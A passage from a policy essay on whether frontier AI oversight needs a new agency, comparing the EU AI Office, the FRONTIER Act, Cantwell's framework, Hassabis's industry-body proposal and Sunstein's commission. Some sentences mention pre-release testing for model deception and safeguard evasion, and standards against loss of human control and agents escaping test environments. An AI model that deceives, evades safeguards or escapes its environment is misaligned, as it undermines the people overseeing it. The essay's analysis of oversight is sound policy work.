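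Two of these principles address gaps the committee listed in incident reporting and independent verification. Burnham presented the principles as the start of an international conversation that Britain would lead during its G20 presidency in 2027. Business Quarter reported in December that he had since indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British bill. For now, developers face no new duty under British law.

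### Whether Britain gave the approach a fair trial

Supporters of sectoral regulation can object that Britain never tried it properly. The government spread £10 million across 14 regulators and relied on principles with no legal force. In evidence to the human rights committee in February 2026, regulators stressed funding and closer cooperation, and warned that new statutory powers alone would not be enough, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI. If well funded, the same system might have dealt with many of the harms the committee found in policing and employment.

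The objection is less convincing for frontier models. If the regulators had received £1 billion, the Financial Conduct Authority would have been much better at examining banks' use of AI, but it would still have had no authority to make a developer fix an unreleased model that could hack into power stations. Parliament could have answered the argument's conclusion by widening an existing regulator's remit to include that authority. This would have been consistent with premise 5, which is about the powers agencies have now.

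Britain's experience therefore supports premise 5 fairly strongly where the risk requires someone to test, correct or stop a general-purpose model before harm occurs. Ministers of both governing parties have acknowledged parts of the problem, and the central function did not solve it. The support would be stronger if the government had published the review it promised in 2024, because a statute that nobody has checked for this purpose could still contain a relevant power.

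Britain's experience cannot show how much harm the missing powers have caused. The country has not suffered a catastrophe from a frontier model, and nobody knows whether a regulator with more authority would have prevented any of the incidents of 2026, most of which happened at American companies. A new British regulator would also have limited reach because most frontier developers train their models abroad, although many of the people who build Google's Gemini models work in London. Britain could fine a foreign developer or bar it from the British market, but its power to make the company change a model worldwide would depend on how much the company wanted British customers.

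## Whether the gap calls for a new agency

Most frontier developers are American, so the US Congress could do far more about them than the British Parliament could. During 2026, senators, executives and law professors proposed almost every kind of body that might oversee these developers. Several of their plans would fill the gap without a new agency, so they are a good test of whether the weak conclusion, that some serious risks fall under nobody's remit, supports the strong one, that a new agency should take them on.

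In its August blueprint for federal law, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), identifies the jobs to be done before considering which institution should do them. Someone has to set minimum standards for developers' safety plans, someone independent has to check that developers meet them, and the government has to be able to see what developers are building. After June's export order on Fable 5, it is reasonable to add the job of making a developer restrict or repair a model, under rules the developer can read beforehand. One body could do all four jobs, but the five premises don't require that.

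The table compares five remedies by whether they deal with the problems in premises 2 to 5. It leaves out premise 1 because every regulator, old or new, has only the powers its statute gives it.

| Remedy | Reaches the developer (premise 2) | Acts before anyone uses the model (premise 3) | Covers risks that cross sectors or belong to none (premise 4) | Adds powers that agencies now lack (premise 5) |
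|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider powers for an existing agency | Yes | Yes, if the law includes unreleased models | Yes, for the risks the law names | Yes |
| A coordinating office | No | Only by passing on warnings | Partly, by combining what agencies know | No |
| Duties enforced in court | Yes | Partly, since penalties follow a violation | Partly, for the risks the law names | Partly; courts can punish but do not test models |
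| A supervised industry body | Yes, once review is compulsory | Yes, for models awaiting release | Partly; it may miss models used only internally | Yes, once review is compulsory |
| A full agency | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The full agency does best because a legislature can give a new agency any power it chooses. But the legislature could give nearly all the same powers to an existing agency, so the case for a new one depends on whether it would use them better than an existing one would.

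### The EU's AI Office

The European Union already has a supervisor for general-purpose AI models that works alongside sectoral authorities. The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up the AI Office in 2024 within its own staff rather than as a separate agency. The office can demand documents from developers of these models and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. If the office finds a serious problem, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses access or ignores such a demand faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

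The Commission has had these enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make models already on the market by August 2025 comply. The office's best-known step so far has been to question OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's hacking incidents. The Commission has not yet fined a developer under these rules.

When a model is built into a product, national authorities supervise the product. The financial supervisor usually oversees a bank's lending software, and the existing medical device authority oversees a medical device. Suppose the triage tool with the hidden flaw were on sale in France. The AI Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use, so a French authority could investigate the software firm. If it could not finish without more information about the underlying model, it could ask the AI Office, which under the Act as adopted in 2024 has 30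 days to supply what is relevant. The office could also pursue the model's developer. No single body would need to understand both emergency medicine and the training of language models.

This is a sensible answer to premise 2, but much of it has yet to be put into practice. Because legislators postponed the rules on high-risk uses to December 2027, the office can enforce duties on models more than a year before national authorities can enforce most of the duties on uses. The Act may also not cover models that a developer uses only internally.

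The office is not independent of politics either. It is part of the Commission, which wants to build up a European AI industry and negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the companies it would fine are based. A commissioner who feared a trade dispute could slow an investigation without saying so.

### More power for the Commerce Department

The nearest American equivalent would be a stronger Commerce Department, which already contains the federal testing center for AI models. In June 2026 OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposed making the center the government's main institution for frontier AI safety. A draft bill released the same month would also have put the center in charge and required large developers to hire licensed auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*.

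The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that the most important requirements in OpenAI's plan, including tests for severe risks and outside audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. The warning is fair, but it applies equally to a new agency, which would have to invent the same methods.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, the two representatives behind the June draft, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July. It moves the main role from the center to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes duties that increase with a developer's size. Large developers would have to publish a safety plan that meets the under secretary's minimum requirements, pass a yearly outside audit and report catastrophic risks from their models, including models they use only internally.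 The very largest would also have to hire a licensed verifier, a private organisation that could see their unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce.

The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. No American agency clearly has the power to suspend internal use today, so the bill would close that gap.

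June's dispute over Fable 5 would have gone differently under this bill. Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details, whereas an emergency order under the bill would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. Anthropic would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, and the secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing. A provisional order would expire after 45 days, and a final one after 90 unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The bill would make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, though an administration could still try an export control on some other ground.

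It is less clear whether the Fable jailbreak would have justified an order. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. Anthropic's main defence was that other models, including Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. The U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), leaves it unclear how much that defence would help. One clause covers only help with a weapon "that is not publicly available", which favours Anthropic. Another exempts information already available from sources other than foundation models. Congress would need to decide whether a developer can defend itself by showing that a rival's model is equally dangerous.

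The bill gives much less attention to the office that would run all this, a complaint made in the LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. None of the nine sections in the official summary provides a budget or staff for the office. The testing center already has far less money than its assignments require, so a poorly funded under secretary would depend on private verifiers for most technical judgements. Verifiers would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry, and the Government Accountability Office would report on their independence every year, but each developer would still hire its own verifier.

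The House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, as LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records. It has not become law and will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would require more of developers before release. Under her plan, outlined in the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), NIST would write measurable standards with other federal agencies. Developers could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met the standards. These would address cyberattacks, weapons, loss of human control and agents that escape from test environments, and would include specialised standards for open models.

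Cantwell's October plan, a set of principles for legislation rather than a bill, does not need a new agency, but some body would have to enforce it. NIST has traditionally written standards without enforcing them, and companies share information with it partly for that reason. If Congress gave NIST power to punish them, they might share less. If Congress gave that power to another part of the Commerce Department, NIST could keep its old role, but the department would still have the awkward job of punishing companies while existing largely to promote American business.

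### Coordination from the White House

A coordinating office is the cheapest remedy and the easiest to create, because a president can set one up without Congress. The current example is the White House Task Force for Super Intelligence, which Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach to AI* reports that Cantwell and the Republican senator Mike Rounds asked Clayton and the White House science office in a letter for a comprehensive approach to AI safety and AI-enabled hacking. The House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act* describes a bill that would improve coordination between government and industry on AI security.

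An intelligence director can combine secret information about foreign hackers with the testing center's findings about models, and can warn the agencies that protect banks and power stations. This helps with the part of premise 4 about risks split among several agencies. Britain tried the same remedy with its central team, and it has the same limit, since it gives its members no new powers. The intelligence director has no power over an American software company's testing.

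### Duties that courts enforce

Congress or a state can also put duties directly on developers and leave enforcement to prosecutors. California already does this without a new agency. Its attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the state's law on catastrophic risk. New York's similar law takes effect in January, and the Illinois legislature passed its own, SB 315, in 2026. The FRONTIER Act would add federal penalties of up to $1 million per day for each violation of its transparency or verification rules.

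Such duties address premise 2, because they apply to the developer whatever its customers do. They also address part of premise 3, because a developer can break a duty to test or report before anyone is hurt. But a prosecutor cannot easily judge whether a developer tested a model well. Under California's law, each company writes its own safety plan, so the clearest violation is failing to follow that plan. A company with a vague plan may be harder to sue than one with a demanding plan, which would give companies a reason to keep their plans vague.

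State enforcement has an advantage over enforcement by any federal agency because state attorneys general do not work for the president. A White House that wanted to protect a company could not order them to stop enforcing the rules against it. The FRONTIER Act would keep some of this advantage by letting them help enforce its rules. It would also stop states from imposing their own new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting.

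Supporters of a single federal law see that restriction as a benefit. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono 2026), a response to Cantwell from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal framework could help consumers and companies only if it replaces state rules, because a patchwork of them is costly and confusing. The cost to frontier developers is easy to exaggerate, since New York has copied California's definitions, but it would grow if states adopted conflicting tests or deadlines. Blocking state laws makes sense if the federal replacement works, but under the FRONTIER Act the replacement depends on an office with no assured budget.

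### An industry body modelled on FINRA

On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a different arrangement in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He recommends a body for frontier AI similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The new body's board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives. The industry would probably provide most of the money, so that the body could pay for scarce experts and large amounts of computing.

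The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds on them would count as frontier. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for hacking and biological capabilities, signs of deception, and attempts to get round safeguards, and would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories on national security. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them to enter the American market. Hassabis would also let the body coordinate a slowdown in development if the danger became serious enough.

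His plan addresses premises 2 and 3 for models being prepared for release to customers, but only once review becomes compulsory. It does less about internal deployment. A developer that never released its best model would not face the 30-day review, and the plan would only encourage best practices such as good security and staff vetting.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Hassabis, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei all want outside testing before release and a body that can limit access to models that are too dangerous. Amodei's preferred comparison is the Federal Aviation Administration, according to SiliconANGLE. Agreement among the three makes a law more likely to pass, but the largest companies can also afford rules that would burden a new competitor. Hassabis partly addresses this by exempting models below the frontier. His suggestion that official frontier status would carry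 prestige is less reassuring, because a regulator should not help market the companies it regulates.

The Trump administration was considering its own version that month. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC, and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it, according to Claims Journal. The plan did not specify which tests the body would run, who would pay for it or what the SEC would do. David Sacks, who still advises the president, said the push for government approval of models was one of the things that helped China's Kimi K3 catch up. The administration has not adopted the plan, and its most prominent step since then has been a voluntary accord.

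Sacks's objection about speed has some force if a review delays American companies and not their rivals. If the best American model were six months ahead of the best open Chinese one, a 30-day wait before release would cut its market lead by a sixth. The wait need not slow research, since the developer could keep training its next model. Hassabis would apply the test to foreign and open models too, though it could do nothing about weights already online.

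Capture is a bigger problem. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares a body funded by AI companies to credit-rating agencies, whose income came from the issuers of the securities they rated. The agencies lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis because of this arrangement. FINRA guards against capture by having more public governors than industry representatives on its board. It also oversees more than 3,000 firms, while a frontier AI body might oversee five to ten. If five companies each paid a fifth of the budget, any one of them could cause a crisis by withholding its share.

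The article suggests separating standard-setting from testing. Money from outside the industry would pay for the standards that define "safe" and "tested", while companies could contribute to shared testing equipment. The article also raises two problems that FINRA did not face in regulating stockbrokers. A body with early access to every leading model would be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies, and allied governments would hesitate to accept standards from an organisation that American companies fund.

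In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) cites accounting as proof that a private standard-setter can become independent. For roughly its first 25 years, the committee that wrote international accounting rules was effectively a club for the profession. In 2001, under pressure from the SEC, it became a board of full-time members who left their firms and were paid by a separate foundation. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards. Gadinis wants a comparable board for AI, with auditors who check each developer against the board's standards.

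This is a good model for standards, but accounting also shows why private bodies need government backing. American companies follow accounting standards largely because the SEC requires it. After auditors failed to stop the fraud at Enron, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect auditors. An AI standards board would probably need similar backing, so some public authority would still need jurisdiction over the developers.

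The accord that Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September lacks this support. Each company promised internal controls, an outside auditor to assess them and a board committee to read the results. Trump said that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The auditors have no common standard to apply, so a company could pass by faithfully following weak controls. According to the accord's text, however, it may later make sense to turn these steps into law.

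### Sunstein's commission and the president's objection

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who once ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, supports creating a new agency. In *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026), he proposes a body with perhaps five members. It could investigate companies, require regular reports, write rules, impose fines and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats, mostly subject to court review. Sunstein is unsure whether it should license models or take money from AI companies, and he calls his notes tentative.

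The campaign group ControlAI similarly proposes turning the federal testing institute into an independent regulator outside the Commerce Department. Gadinis reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wants a pause in development until a new cabinet agency is in place. In principle, such an agency could address the last four premises, because Congress could give it power over training, internal use and release.

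A new agency's traditional advantage over an office inside the Commerce Department would be independence. Presidents could remove the members of many American commissions only for good cause. But the Supreme Court largely ended that protection in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026. According to Gadinis, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the president. Sunstein thinks it unlikely, though not impossible, that Congress could make an AI commission independent. He suggests that a president might publicly promise not to dismiss members without cause, but admits that nobody could enforce the promise.

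Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, one of Sunstein's precedents, in 2010. In February 2025 a new acting director told its staff to stop most of their work, although the statute had not changed. An AI agency could become just as inactive under a president who opposed regulation, or it could harass companies that a president disliked.

Trump has a simpler objection to an agency, which is that he alone should regulate AI. On 14 September he posted that the only guardrail it needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not*). This in effect denies premise 5, because it assumes that the president already has the powers he needs. But a president mostly has to use powers that Congress has granted, and it is still unclear whether export law lets the government suspend access to a model.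 If his authority is doubtful, a capable president can still get a company to cooperate by bluffing, but only as long as nobody challenges him in court.

John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, replied that Congress has a job to do. He has worked with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill that would make frontier developers guard against catastrophic risks and accept federal oversight, and in September he hoped to reintroduce it soon. *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails* (Kight, 2026) reports that he also said Trump was "not really dug in" against guardrails. The accord six days later included a line about future laws, which suggests that Thune may be right.

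Gadinis reads Trump's post as a warning that any AI regulator would follow the president's orders. That is a strong reason to distrust a regulator with wide discretion, but having no regulator does not keep politics out of these decisions. In June the government shut off Fable 5 without an AI agency or a published standard. A law like the FRONTIER Act would leave the decision with an official the president can fire, but that official would have to write down reasons, meet a definition, let the order expire and defend it in court. Those limits would protect developers about equally well whether the official ran a new commission or part of the Commerce Department.

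For the United States, then, the gap is a weak argument for a separate agency. Such an agency might still have a bigger budget and a leader with no other responsibilities, and it would not share a department with officials whose job is to promote business. But these advantages have to outweigh the time it takes to build an agency, and the agency would no longer have much protection from the White House. The argument could be stronger in a country whose courts still allow independent regulators.

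### Dividing the work with sectoral agencies

The original argument was about faults and risks that existing regulators cannot deal with, so a remedy has to be judged partly by what it would add to their work. One test is the flawed model inside the triage tool, the bank's assistant and the mathematics tutor. Three agencies could act against the deployers, but none could clearly make the developer repair the model.

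| Plan | Work of the model-level body | Work of sectoral agencies | Could it make the developer repair the flaw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Supervises general-purpose models | Supervise products and uses; can ask the office about a model | Probably, if the developer had broken its duties |
| FRONTIER Act | Deals with catastrophic risks from frontier models | Continue as now | Probably not; the harm is too small |
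| Hassabis's standards body | Tests frontier models before release | Some help with national security tests | Perhaps, if the body considered the flaw critical |
| Cantwell's framework | Sets standards and requires audits | Help NIST to develop standards | Depends on the standards |
| Sunstein's commission | Makes and enforces rules for AI companies | Not specified | Probably, if its rules covered such flaws |

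The FRONTIER Act divides the work most clearly. It focuses on a few catastrophic risks and preserves states' power to regulate how people use AI. This avoids most duplication with the FDA or a banking supervisor, but the bill would not help in the case that best illustrates premise 2, because the harms there, though serious, fall far short of its definition of a catastrophe.

Congress could deal with such faults separately and more cheaply. It could require developers to warn their business customers about known safety flaws and fix them within a reasonable time, much as carmakers must report and remedy defects. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could enforce that duty, and the FDA or a banking supervisor could alert the FTC to flaws. This would not require a new agency, and experts on catastrophic risk would not have to spend time on faulty tutoring software.

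Cantwell's plan is broader. Besides catastrophic risks, it covers protections for children, support for workers and human oversight of AI in consequential decisions. Sectoral agencies already have rules on some of these subjects, so a hospital or an employer might have to satisfy two sets of requirements. But Cantwell wants NIST to work with other agencies on the standards for frontier models, which would make contradictions less likely if those agencies had real influence over them.

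Sunstein's commission, by contrast, might consult the wrong people. He says it might have to consult the Secretary of Defense, the Secretary of State and the White House budget director. They could help with a foreign threat, but none of them knows how a hospital would cope if its triage software stopped working overnight.

The FRONTIER Act has a similar omission. Under its standard, a model is acceptably safe if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and many of those benefits arise in hospitals, banks and laboratories. The bill provides for panels of experts on particular catastrophic risks to advise on licensing verifiers, but its official summary mentions no requirement that the secretary consult sectoral regulators before suspending a model. One sentence could add a duty to consult the most affected regulators, and a new commission would need that duty as much as the Commerce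 Department would.
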